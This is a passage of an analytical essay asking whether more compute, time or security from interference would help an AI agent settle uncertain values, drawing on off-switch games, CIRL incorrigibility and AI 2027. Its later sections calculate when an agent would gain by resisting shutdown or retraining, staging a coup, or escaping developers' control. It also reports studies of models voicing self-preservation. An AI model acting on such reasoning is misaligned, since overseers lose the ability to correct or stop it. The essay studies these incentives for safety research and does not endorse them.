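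However, a sorting can have a good score and still contain the wrong values. Kwisthout's *Structure Approximation of Most Probable Explanations in Bayesian Networks* distinguishes solutions whose value is close to the best from solutions that resemble the best. Suppose the best possible sorting of the assistant's judgments scores 1,000, and its judgments about discovery and approval account for 50 of those points. A method that guarantees a score of at least 878 could get that whole conflict wrong and still meet the guarantee. If the assistant wants to be sure it has resolved that conflict correctly, the approximation may not be enough, and it would then have to do the hard search.

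The model also covers only relations between pairs of elements, so it leaves out conflicts among three or more, which are common in ethics. For instance, the assistant may think that it should publish all its results and that it should keep a patient's data private, and it may believe that this result can't be published without the data. Any two of these are compatible, but the three together are not. Thagard and Verbeurgt note that constraints on three or more elements are computationally very difficult. More compute could help an agent with thousands of such conflicts. It is hard to say how many agents have that many, because nobody has written out any agent's values in this form.

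### What no amount of data reveals

Instead of reconciling its judgments, the assistant could try to infer its values from its behaviour by running itself through millions of choices and finding the goal that best explains them. This would take a lot of compute, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this method can't work on its own.

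"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) divides an agent into two parts. The *reward function* scores every action in every situation, and so represents what the agent wants. The *planner* turns the reward function into behaviour, and contains all the agent's skill, bias and weakness. An observer sees only the behaviour, called the *policy*. The paper's first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces that policy, which proves the theorem.

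If the assistant always chooses approval over discovery, it may want approval and be good at getting it, want discovery but be too weak to resist praise, or even want to be hated and be very bad at achieving that. More tests won't separate these explanations, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even if the observer knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation. An observer that can't rule any of them out also can't act safely on a guess. For any course of action it picks, there is some reward function under which that choice falls short of the best one by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

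Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out absurd ones, where simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Some absurd explanations are among the simplest. One is that the agent wants nothing and just follows its routine. Another is that it wants to do exactly what it does and never makes a mistake. Reversing both the reward function and the planner also gives an explanation about as simple as the original, in which the agent wants the opposite of what it seemed to want and is very bad at getting it. They conjecture that the explanation most people would find reasonable is probably more complicated than these, because it has to include the details of the agent's biases. They support this with evidence such as people's disagreements about what counts as rational. Counting the program's running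 time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem.

They conclude that methods which infer a person's preferences from behaviour can't establish a reasonable reward function, "no matter how powerful they become", without *normative assumptions* about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake. Observation can't supply these assumptions. People work out what others want all the time, so they must share many of them.

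A language model trained on human writing has probably picked up many of these assumptions too, which could make more data and compute useful again. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that, given a few assumptions, the rest can be learned from data. But the assistant needs an assumption about whether its pull towards approval is a value or a weakness, and people differ about such things. Even one person's assessment of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

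The assistant has one advantage over an outside observer, because it might be able to look inside itself. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who is playing poker with Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob has been betting as if his were stronger, and she decides to stay in. She may want to win his money, and stay in because her cards give her good odds. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and stay in because his confidence suggests that he will. Her action is the same either way, but if we could read the algorithm she used, we could see whether her decision was based on the cards or on Bob's behaviour.

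This works only if we know what the parts of the algorithm stand for, since a variable labelled "chance of winning" might track something else. The assistant may need some compute to interpret its own workings, but it would first need access to its weights, and extra copies of itself wouldn't give it that access.

### Do larger models have clearer values?

Experiments on language models offer some evidence about what more compute does. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models which outcome they preferred in pairs drawn from a list of 500. The list included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They then checked whether each model's answers were consistent with one another.

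Larger models were more consistent. One test counted cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. A single scale of value also predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option they had ranked highest more than 60% of the time.

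This is evidence that coherence rises with scale, but it is less helpful to an agent that wants to settle its values, because the compute went into training larger models on more data. None of these models began with unclear values and reasoned its way to clear ones. An agent that used a seized datacenter to train a larger successor might get a successor with clear values, but it would have no guarantee that they were the agent's own.

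Few people would defend the values that Mazeika and colleagues found. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. When asked directly, a model may deny having such preferences. An agent that found a pattern like this in its own choices would have to decide whether the pattern was a value or a mistake, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that this can't be determined from behaviour.

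Larger models' values also resembled one another more. Bentham's Bulldog treats agreement between different AIs as a sign that they are finding the truth, but Mazeika and colleagues suspect that these models' values are similar because the models learned from much of the same text.

### Does thinking for longer help?

A model that spends more compute on each question is closer to an agent reflecting on its values. Developers now train many models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and several studies have looked at how this affects the models' moral judgment.

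*MoReBench* (2025) tests moral reasoning with 1,000 dilemmas. For each dilemma, experts in moral philosophy listed what good reasoning should include or avoid. The 53 experts wrote 23,018 criteria in total. The researchers scored the reasoning of 14 models on half of the dilemmas. In all five model families they compared, a smaller model outscored the largest. Scores were almost unrelated to performance in mathematics, coding or general reasoning, or to user ratings, with correlations between −0.25 and 0.22.

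The researchers suspect that smaller models did well because they write out more of their reasoning, which gives them more chances to meet a criterion. When they corrected for length, the largest model came first in four of the five families. So the results don't show that large models reason worse about ethics, though they suggest that whatever makes a model better at mathematics doesn't automatically make it better at ethical reasoning.

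In a check of *MoReBench*'s scoring, one group of experts wrote high-quality arguments for one side of 30 dilemmas, and another group argued for the other side. The two sets of arguments scored 0.53 and 0.55, which is not a significant difference. The test is meant to be neutral between sides, but this neutrality means that a model could raise its score to the maximum without getting any closer to a conclusion.

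In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five models 100 scenarios, first with reasoning mode off (or, for one model, at its minimum) and then on. Turning it on changed between 1% and 9% of a model's verdicts. The ethical theory a model cited changed more often, in 9% to 19% of cases. Agreement between the models barely changed, from 0.78 to 0.79 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

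On the 21 scenarios where the models had disagreed without reasoning, agreement rose from 0.08 to 0.23 with reasoning. This is only weak evidence that thinking helps with hard cases, because the plausible range for the change, from a fall of 0.05 to a rise of 0.36, includes no improvement. Madur also picked these scenarios because the models disagreed about them the first time, so some of the rise could be chance disagreements disappearing on a second try. The amount of thinking was small too, averaging from 33 tokens (short pieces of text) per answer in one model to 2,639 in another. An agent with a datacenter could think for vastly longer, and we can't infer from this experiment what would happen then.

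Thinking does seem to help models act on judgments they already have. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) studied two models that sometimes act against their own stated moral judgment. Asking a model to consider what was at stake before acting brought its choices closer to its judgment than giving it a non-moral task of the same length did. After the moral reasoning, the tendency to act against its judgment was about 30% of what it was after the other task in Llama-3.1, and about 72% in OLMo-3. In OLMo-3, just naming the relevant norm produced about a third of the effect. The reasoning was limited to 512 tokens, less than two pages of text, so this benefit is well within anyone's permitted compute.

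What a model thinks about may matter more than how long it thinks. *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) reports that prompts built around value systems and ethical theories significantly improved the performance of 12 open models on four sets of moral questions. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) compared 14 models on 27 dilemmas and found that reasoning made them more decisive and their justifications more coherent, but could also take them further from what most people think. Moving away from human opinion isn't necessarily an error for an agent looking for its own values, but the agent couldn't tell whether it was finding those values or talking itself out of them.

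More thinking can also make a model worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked models trivial questions whose answer was always two, such as how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange, and surrounded them with irrelevant numbers or code. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90%. DeepSeek R1's fell from 70% to 30% when there were five distractions and no set reasoning length. The models' reasoning often included the simple answer and then returned to the distractions.

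The same study included logic puzzles in which every clue rules out some of the possibilities, which is fairly close to reconciling a set of judgments. Several models did better on these when asked to reason for longer. When the models chose the length themselves, their longer attempts at a given puzzle were usually less accurate than their shorter ones. A confused model may simply write more, so the extra length may not have caused the errors. Longer reasoning did no harm on standard arithmetic tests. For questions that depend on knowing facts, *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) likewise found that more reasoning doesn't reliably help.

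These models date from 2025, and newer ones may have lost some of these weaknesses. A wrong count is easy to catch, because everyone can see that an apple and an orange make two. Gema and colleagues also found that Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more desire for self-preservation when it reasoned for longer. The extra reasoning may have brought out a preference the model already had, or repetition may have strengthened another distraction. Running the model for ten times as long would produce more of the same reasoning, and we would still have to decide which explanation was right.

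## More time

Extra computers let an agent do more thinking each day, but they don't always let it finish sooner, because some thoughts depend on the results of others. Whether a lack of time slows value clarification depends on what kind of time the agent lacks.

### Three kinds of time

*Calendar time* is the time that passes in the outside world. *Thinking time* is the total thinking that all of an agent's copies do, measured in years of one person's thought. *Serial depth* is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each step depends on the result of the one before.

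The copies of Agent-4 in *AI 2027* do 18 million years of thinking per calendar year, but each runs at 60 times human speed, so no single line of thought can advance more than 60 years in that time. One copy can continue another's line of thought, but only from the point the other has reached.

Running more copies of an agent adds only thinking time, but running them faster adds serial depth as well. Seizing a datacenter would mostly let the agent run more copies, since the chips there would probably be similar to those it already uses. Spreading a single copy over more chips can speed it up, but only to a point, because the chips have to wait for one another's results.

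Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, gives the most that extra copies can do for a task of fixed size. If a fraction *s* of the work is serial and *N* copies share the rest equally, they finish faster than a single copy by a factor of

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*).

Suppose a tenth of the work of settling an agent's values is serial. Ten copies of the agent finish 5.3 times as fast as one, 100 copies finish 9.2 times as fast, and 300,000 copies finish 9.9997 times as fast. No number of copies can finish ten times as fast, because adding copies doesn't shorten the serial tenth. If a seizure gave the agent 300 million copies instead of 300,000, it would finish about 0.003% sooner. The extra copies would halve the time only if the serial part were less than about 1/300,000 of the work.

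An agent could also use extra copies to take on a bigger task in the same time, for instance by considering a thousand times as many cases. That would help an agent that had considered too few cases, but it wouldn't let any line of thought go deeper.

### Which steps have to wait

Nobody seems to have measured how much of reflection has to be done serially. Some of it can clearly be done in parallel. For example, the research assistant torn between discovery and approval can have thousands of copies each consider a different case, while other copies collect the arguments on each side.

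Revising a principle is harder to divide up. The assistant might start with the principle that discovery comes first unless someone is relying on the work. It checks this against its judgments, finds one that doesn't fit, and either changes the principle or gives up the judgment. What it should check next depends on which of the two it changed. If each round takes a week of thought at human speed, an assistant thinking sixty times faster finishes a round in under three hours and 100 rounds in 12 days. An agent this fast has time for many successive steps in any process that consists only of its own thinking.

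Other steps depend on the outside world. People often find out whether they can accept a principle by living with it. Someone who resolves always to be frank about friends' work may think differently after losing a friend over it. The assistant could likewise put discovery first for a year and see whether it still agreed with the principle after hearing its raters' complaints. The raters complain at human speed, so this takes a calendar year, during which each copy could do 60 years of thinking. The assistant could simulate the raters instead, but only if it can predict them well and would react to the simulation as it would to real people.

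Seizing power doesn't speed up any of this. More hardware won't make the raters respond faster, and if the assistant overthrew them, it would no longer get the honest complaints it was waiting for.

### Patience and deadlines

Seizing power could, however, remove a deadline, which an agent would want only if it had one. A patient agent that expects to keep running, and to keep its options open, can do its assigned work, reflect when its developers allow it to, and make up its mind in fifty years. By waiting, it loses nothing and avoids the risk of losing everything in an attempted coup.

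In *AI 2027*, by contrast, the company's safety researchers want to stop using Agent-4 after someone leaks a memo about its misalignment, but a committee votes 6–4 to continue. If two members had voted the other way, Agent-4 would have had no more time to reflect. Its developers also want a successor quickly, because a Chinese competitor is two months behind. But even with a two-month deadline, each copy would have the equivalent of ten years to think at sixty times human speed, though it would also have to work during that time.

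An agent in this position is short of time only because someone may replace it, so it is limited by security rather than time. Suppose it needs five more calendar years and has a 10% chance of being replaced each year. If it waits, it has a 59% chance of finishing. If a failed coup would get it deleted, a coup improves its chance of finishing only if it is more than 59% likely to succeed. An agent certain to be replaced next month has much less to lose, and even a coup with poor odds would improve its chances. The amount of thinking an agent has left to do matters because it determines how long the agent is exposed to replacement.

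### What longer deliberation does in people

So far I have assumed that an agent gets closer to its values the longer it thinks. Studies of people give some reason to doubt this.

In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) compared 49 college students' preferences among strawberry jams with experts' ratings. Students who first analysed why they felt as they did about the jams agreed less with the experts than those who did not. In a second study, 243 students chose college courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than those of students who did neither.

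Experts are an odd standard for what a student values, because someone who likes a jam that experts dislike hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) acknowledge that a change of attitude after reflection isn't harmful in itself, and that the new attitude might be better informed. For a standard closer to people's own values, they let participants choose a poster to take home and asked three weeks later how satisfied they were with it. Those who had analysed their reasons before choosing were less satisfied.

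A likely explanation is that people who analyse their reasons concentrate on the ones that are easy to put into words, which may not be the ones that matter to them. A language model that reasons in writing could go wrong in the same way. But the students were thinking briefly about minor purchases and courses, and most of them couldn't check their stated reasons against what actually motivated them. An agent that could inspect its own workings might be able to do so. These experiments show that reflection can make preferences worse, but not what years of careful reflection would do, even in people.

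Philosophers have much more practice than most people at reflecting on values. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, gave professional philosophers and two comparison groups a series of moral scenarios in different orders. The order affected all three groups' judgments by similar amounts. It also substantially affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. This is a difficulty for reflective equilibrium, because if the order of the scenarios shifts principles and judgments in the same direction, they can fit together well and both be wrong.

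Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, tested whether a pause to think would reduce the effects of order and wording on people's judgments. They used the trolley problem, in which you can save several people from a runaway trolley by causing one person's death, and a choice between two responses to a deadly disease. In the standard version of the disease problem, 600 people are at risk, and you can either save 200 for certain or take a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. People choose differently when the same options are described by how many will die. The philosophers were as susceptible to these effects as academics from other fields. Making participants wait and encouraging them to think of variants of the case and other ways of describing it didn't reduce the effects.

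A pause in the middle of a questionnaire adds very little time, so this doesn't show that a year of reflection would fail. Unlike the philosophers, an AI could give five cases to fresh copies of itself in all 120 possible orders and see which judgments changed. The copies could work at the same time, so the test would take some compute but hardly any calendar time. It would reveal which judgments depended on order, though not which order to trust.

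Surveys of professional philosophers give a sense of what happens over years. In 2009, about 56% of 931 philosophers accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 28% moral anti-realism (Bourget and Chalmers 2014). *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey* reports figures of about 62% and 26% among 1,785 philosophers. The later survey covered a broader group, so some of the difference may come from who answered. Either way, a large minority still favoured anti-realism after eleven years of professional argument. In *Philosophers on Philosophy*, Bourget and Chalmers don't treat the majority view as a guide to the truth, because it isn't clear to them that philosophy tends to converge on the truth.

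The surveys compare populations, so they can't show what happens to one mind that keeps thinking. Philosophers retire, and new ones start again from the beginning. Philosophers also sometimes advance their careers by disagreeing with one another, and they have no agreed way to tell when an inquiry is finished. If all 1,785 had thought full-time for the eleven years, they would have done about 20,000 years of thinking. Agent-4's copies could match that in under ten hours, but no copy would have done more than 24 days' thinking on any line of thought, whereas each philosopher had eleven years. If philosophers disagree because deep lines of thought take longer than a human career, a fast AI with decades to run might get further than they have. If they disagree because they lack a concept that would settle the matter, or because nothing could settle it, extra decades might change very little.

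### Models with nothing to do

Experimenters have also left language models to talk at length without a task, usually by connecting two copies of the same model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did this for its system card on Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), a report on the model's abilities and behaviour. The prompts were open-ended, such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of conversations, the two copies soon began discussing consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely and used spiritual or poetic language. By 30 turns, most conversations had turned to themes of cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with Sanskrit, strings of emoji or blank messages. In 200 of these conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of about 96 times per conversation, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

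Anthropic named this end point the "spiritual bliss" attractor, where an *attractor* is a state that a process tends to settle into from many starting points. Anthropic had not deliberately trained the model to behave this way. The model still reached this state within 50 turns in about 13% of tests that gave it a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one.

When copies of Claude Opus 4 could end their conversations whenever they liked, they did so after about seven turns, before the spiritual part began. That would be odd if bliss were what they most wanted, so the conversations may not show what a model cares about most once it has time to itself. However, when Anthropic showed Claude Opus 4 the transcripts, it said the conversations contained much that it valued and should continue.

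Anthropic ran a similar experiment on several models for its system card on Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), with 200 conversations of 30 turns for each model. The results varied a great deal between models:

- Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations, but in fewer than 5% of those of Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.
- Spiritual bliss was the end point of 32% of Claude Opus 4.1's conversations, and of none from the 4.5 generation onwards.
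- Claude Opus 4.6 ended up exchanging single emoji in 57% of its conversations.
- Mythos Preview spent 55% of its conversations ending in coherent but circular discussion of why the two copies couldn't finish.

These end points more likely reflect conversational habits, which changed from model to model as training changed, than the models' deepest values. If they were deepest values, Claude would have gone from valuing cosmic unity to valuing emoji in about a year. Anthropic is unsure whether the differences amount to personalities or are only stylistic tendencies from training.

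Models from other companies also settle into habits. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had copies of the same model debate each other for 20 turns, testing seven models on 20 controversial topics. They mapped each message to a point in a space where similar texts lie close together, and subtracted the effect of the topic. The debates started in the same region, but each model's debates drifted to a characteristic region of their own. This also happened when the copies had no side to defend. The end regions reflect style as well as opinion, so they don't show that the models reached fixed views. A post called *models have some pretty funny attractor states* describes similar drift in many models over 30 turns, including a conversation in which two copies ended up repeating "Grades are local" to each other.

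Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* suggests how this could happen. If an image generator has a slight bias and keeps reworking its own output, the bias grows until the picture is a caricature. A model's slight tendency towards spiritual talk could grow in the same way, because each copy responds to text that already has that tendency and adds a little more. If so, the end point reflects a real tendency in the model but exaggerates its strength. That is a problem for an agent trying to settle how much it values discovery against approval, because it needs to know the relative strength of each.

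*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) provides the best evidence that these conversations affect more than style. The study gave models questionnaires about what the world is like and tests of how safely they handled harmful requests. Six of the models, each from a different company, also took these after 60-message conversations between two copies of the same model. The conversations consistently shifted the models' stated views and made their responses safer, and responses were safest after the models reached spiritual bliss. This makes the drift look more benign, but a safer response need not be closer to what the model valued before. A contemplative prompt of only 171 words also changed the models' answers on more than half of the positions in one questionnaire, so a change of view after a long conversation is poor evidence that the model has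 discovered anything.

Drift would count as value clarification only if it resolved something the agent was unsure of, for reasons the agent could examine and still accept afterwards. Little in these conversations meets that standard. But nobody had asked the models to work out their values, and an agent with goal uncertainty would at least have a question to pursue. Anthropic found that its models sometimes began by inventing a small task or question to explore together, then lost track of it within a few turns. A model like that would have to learn to stick to a question before extra time could help it much.

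## Security from interference

An agent with plenty of compute and time can still fail to settle its values if someone stops it, changes it or misleads it. Each of these does a different kind of damage. Any of them could happen to the research assistant from the earlier example, which is torn between discovery and approval, when it is halfway through working out which matters more to it.

### Stopped, retrained or misled

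If its developers switch the assistant off but keep its weights and notes, it can carry on from where it stopped once someone switches it back on. Deletion is worse, but the assistant can still continue if one stored copy survives. Bostrom observes that software agents can easily change bodies or make exact duplicates of themselves, so they may have little reason to preserve any particular body and more reason to make sure their goals continue. For this kind of security, the assistant needs some storage space and someone willing to restart it, which is much less than a datacenter.

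The damage from retraining depends on what values are. If they are facts about the assistant's present make-up, retraining destroys what the assistant was studying, though a stored copy of the old weights would preserve it. If values are the output of an idealization procedure, retraining changes the starting point and perhaps also which procedures the assistant trusts. If the assistant has to make its values by committing to them and hasn't yet done so, it has much less to lose. If there is a moral truth, retraining can't change it, though it could make the assistant better or worse at finding it.

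Manipulation does a different kind of harm, because the reflection continues. Someone who wanted the assistant to favour approval could choose what it reads, or leave false records of its training for it to find. The assistant would then reach a conclusion with no sign that anything had gone wrong. This may take little effort, since a short prompt easily shifted models' stated views in experiments by Lopez-Sola and colleagues.

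Working out one's values fails without protection from manipulation, whereas a shutdown usually only delays it. Retraining can cause either failure or delay, depending on whether anyone kept a copy from before the retraining and whether the retrained agent would still want to look at it.

### What an agent guards before it knows its goals

The usual argument that agents guard their goals assumes that they know what those goals are. The assistant doesn't know its own goals, so it can't tell whether a retrained version would serve them worse. Retraining might even give it the values it was about to settle on.

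Some philosophers doubt the argument even for agents with definite goals. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that an agent that gives up a goal is not being instrumentally irrational, because it never fails to take the means to a goal it still has. A reply on the forum LessWrong uses the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. According to the reply, if she doesn't press it, she makes a mistake on the first day, when she still wants a blue wall and keeping the goal is a necessary means to getting one. She does nothing wrong on the second day, since by then she no longer cares about the wall.

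The reply seems right about Marian if she wants a blue wall even if she no longer cares about it when it is finished. Another commenter puts the difference in symbols, using *V*₀ for the values an agent has now and *V*ₜ for the values it will have at a later time *t*. One kind of agent scores the state of the world at every later time by *V*₀, so it has a reason to protect its values. Another kind scores each state by *V*ₜ, so it has no such reason and would even like to give itself values that are very easy to satisfy, if it could.

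This distinction also applies to the assistant. If it only wants to satisfy whatever values it ends up with, retraining doesn't threaten it and may be a shortcut. It has something to protect only if it is uncertain about a fixed target, such as the values it would reach by reflecting well from where it is now. Suppose it thinks discovery and approval are equally likely to be that target, and retraining would leave it devoted to one of them. Whichever one its developers picked, it would have a 50% chance of ending up with the right value. So although it is drawn to both, it has as much reason to resist being made to love discovery as approval, in order to protect the process by which it could learn which is right.

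Wei Dai (2019), who writes about the philosophical side of AI safety, compares philosophy in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* to a machine that can keep revising its answer and never signals that it has finished. If you had only one such machine, needed its answers and couldn't work out how to build another, you would put layers of protection around it. Under the heading "Protect the trajectory?", he lists some ways to do this for philosophy. People could coordinate globally to stop technological progress, or someone could stop it by gaining a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overrule everyone else. AIs could also take their goals from simulated humans living in a safe virtual environment.

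An agent that applied this to its own reflection would have a reason to want power even if it knew none of its own goals. But a decisive advantage is only one item on the list. The others protect the thinking by agreement or by giving it a safe place to happen. The comparison also assumes that the machine, left alone, will eventually reach the right answer. One commenter on the post doubts that anyone can specify a reasoning process that we could protect and run forever with complete confidence in the outcome.

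### Telling sound reflection from corrupted reflection

An agent that protects its reflection on its values from interference may be protecting a mistake. Suppose an AI assistant has spent a month reading material chosen by someone who wanted it to value approval highly. It now finds the case for approval convincing. It also judges that its reflection was sound and should be protected, above all from developers who want to undo the month's effects.

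As a precaution, the assistant could store a copy of itself every week and later ask the old copies what they think of its new conclusions, or it could let several copies reflect on different material without contact. Disagreement between copies would show that something had affected them, but an older copy might disagree only because it hadn't yet heard a good argument. The assistant also can't test for a kind of error that it has never thought of. Wei Dai raises this problem for attempts to imitate human philosophy with trained models, which might fail on whole classes of questions that nobody yet knows to ask.

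Even without a manipulator, an agent may steer its own reflection. Armstrong (2015) points out in *Motivated Value Selection* that an agent that updates its values is selecting its future values. This is like a series of agents, each using new information to decide the values of the next. If this week's assistant leans towards discovery, it can give next week's assistant a reading list that leans the same way. It would then be protecting its current preference while believing it was protecting an open inquiry.

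An agent that takes these possibilities seriously has a reason to want outside correction, since other people may notice what it can't. But doubt about its own reasoning can also lead it to avoid correction. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that advanced AI agents will probably not be certain of revising their beliefs correctly, because following the standard rule for updating probabilities is NP-hard and because physical systems can malfunction. Neth shows that an agent with such doubts can sometimes rationally refuse free information. If the assistant thinks a clever critic might talk it into something false, it may do better not to listen, though to an observer it would look just like an agent protecting a delusion.

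### When correction carries information

A machine can learn something about what it was doing from an engineer's decision to switch it off, but not from a lightning strike that has the same effect. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a model based on this difference. A robot considering an action can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a human decides whether to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the human, but it doesn't know whether the action would be good for her.

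Suppose the action is worth either +10 or −12, with equal chances, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the robot acts at once, it can expect (10 − 12)/2 = −1. A perfect judge would let the good action through and stop the bad one, so deferring to her is worth 10/2 = 5. If she gets it wrong at rate *e*, she blocks some good actions and lets through some bad ones, and deferring is worth

½(1 − *e*) × 10 − ½*e* × 12 = 5 − 11*e*.

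This is still better than doing nothing unless she is wrong more than 5/11 of the time, or about 45%.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that deferring to a human who always chooses correctly is never worse than the robot's best alternative, and is strictly better if the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. The gain is the smaller of the expected benefit from the cases where the action is good and the expected loss from those where it is bad. In the example, these are 5 and 6, so the gain is 5. With a less reliable human, the result depends on how unsure the robot is. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because the car has little uncertainty about what it is supposed to do and the toddler is a poor judge of it.

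An agent doesn't need to be very sure of itself before a judge's occasional errors matter. Neth imagines an AI assistant, Rob, that is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90, so it is 90% sure that she would want it. Booking without asking has an expected value of 40, and asking an Alice who always answers correctly has an expected value of 40.5. If there is more than about a 1.2% chance that her answer is misleading, Rob does better to book without asking. In the earlier example, where the robot had no idea whether the action was good, it could tolerate errors up to 45% of the time. Successful value clarification therefore makes an agent somewhat harder to correct, because it reduces the agent's uncertainty about its goals.

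Neth also separates deferring from learning. Rob has to do what Alice says if it defers, but can still choose for itself if it only listens. When 2% of Alice's answers are misleading, listening is worth exactly 40, because Rob will book the hotel whatever she says, and deferring is worth slightly less. An agent like this is willing to hear people's criticism but will ignore it whenever the agent is confident enough.

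### Whose values the judge knows

In the off-switch game, the robot's payoff is the human's payoff by definition, so her verdict is evidence about exactly what the robot is trying to learn. The research assistant is trying to learn its own values, and its developers' verdicts help only as far as they track those values. If the verdicts don't track them at all, the developers are wrong by the assistant's standards half the time. Deferring to them in the example is then worth −0.5, and being switched off by them gives the assistant no information about its values. If they are wrong only 20% of the time, deferring is worth 2.8, which is still much better than acting blindly.

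The developers could be reliable for either of two reasons. The assistant may partly care about what people want, and people are often the best judges of that. The developers may also know things about the assistant that it doesn't, such as which answers its training rewarded or what researchers found by studying its network.

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, study what happens when a human and an AI each know something the other doesn't. They assume that the human is rational and still wants the same thing as the AI. The AI can always defer to her without losing anything if she knows everything it knows, and it never needs to defer if it knows everything she knows.

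In between, the best plan can be to act without asking in some cases and ask in others. In one of their examples, an AI has code for deleting some files. Only the AI knows whether the code is for an old or a new operating system, and only the human knows which system she has. Running matching code is worth 3 on the old system and 5 on the new one. Running old code on the new system is worth −1, while running new code on the old system crashes the computer and is worth −5. If the AI always asks, the best expected value is 1. If it runs old code without asking and asks about new code, the expected value rises to 1.75, because old code at worst fails harmlessly.

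The assistant and its developers may be in a similar position. The assistant knows which arguments it has considered, and the developers know how they trained it. If both also wanted the same outcome, the assistant should settle some questions alone and leave others to the developers. Garber and colleagues warn that this balance is hard to adjust from outside, because giving the human more information, or the AI less, can make the AI defer less often.

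### Doubts the agent doesn't have

Correction can also fail because the agent is uncertain about the wrong things. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows this with a programming mistake in an AI that is supposed to learn what a human wants. The AI can take a safe path worth 1 or a risky path worth either 2 or −50, depending on a fact that only the human knows. There is a 10% chance that the AI's reward function has a plus sign where it should have a minus. A faulty AI calculates that the risky path is worth either 2 or 54. It will take that path whatever the human tells it, because both values are higher than the safe path's.

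In half of the faulty cases, the true value is −50, so the mistake reduces the expected value by 2.5. The human can gain at most 2, so no instructions she gives can make the game worth playing. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because a faulty AI calculates a higher expected value from ignoring it. Programming the AI to always obey the switch raises the expected value to 0.9. But if the AI can find a route that avoids the switch, a faulty one will take it.

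The same could happen to an agent that is working out its own values. If the assistant is unsure how to weigh discovery against approval, it has a reason to accept help. But if its developers tell it that both were accidents of training and that it should care about something else, its reasoning may not allow for that possibility. It would then treat their attempt to retrain it as interference rather than evidence.

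A related objection is known as the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents it as the reply of MIRI, Yudkowsky's research organisation, to CHAI, Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley. CHAI favours building AIs that are uncertain about human preferences. In the article's example, an AI designed to satisfy those preferences plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour, but isn't quite sure what that colour is. The AI has a reason to consult people about colours, but once it has learned all it can from them, it has no further reason to defer. Since it can predict this, it may prefer to stay on, finish learning and act on the result rather than let people switch it off.

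Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note a similar weakness in their own model, which assumes that the human is the robot's only source of information about its objective. They write that if there were other sources, the robot might have an incentive to disable the switch, learn from those sources, and then decide. An agent that can reflect on its own values always has another source. Suppose that in the +10 or −12 example, the developers would be wrong 20% of the time and the assistant's own reflection would be wrong 10% of the time. Relying on the developers is worth 2.8, and relying on its own reflection is worth 3.9. Escaping the developers' control could therefore add at most 1.1 in this case, before subtracting any risk. It would add nothing if the developers let the assistant finish reflecting and then left the decision to it.

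Defenders of goal uncertainty reply that if an AI's list of possibilities includes people's true values and the AI identifies them correctly, its refusal to shut down serves those values and is not a failure. On this view, the danger comes from a list that omits the true values, which is Carey's problem. This is a fair answer for an AI whose goal is to serve people. It is much less reassuring for an agent looking for its own values, because the agent could find them and still have good reason to resist us.

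The objection also tends to overstate what the agent loses by accepting shutdown. Its developers might repair and restart it, and the repaired version might continue working on the same question. In that case, how much the agent minds being shut down depends on whether it would accept the repaired version's answer as its own.

### What safety does to people's values

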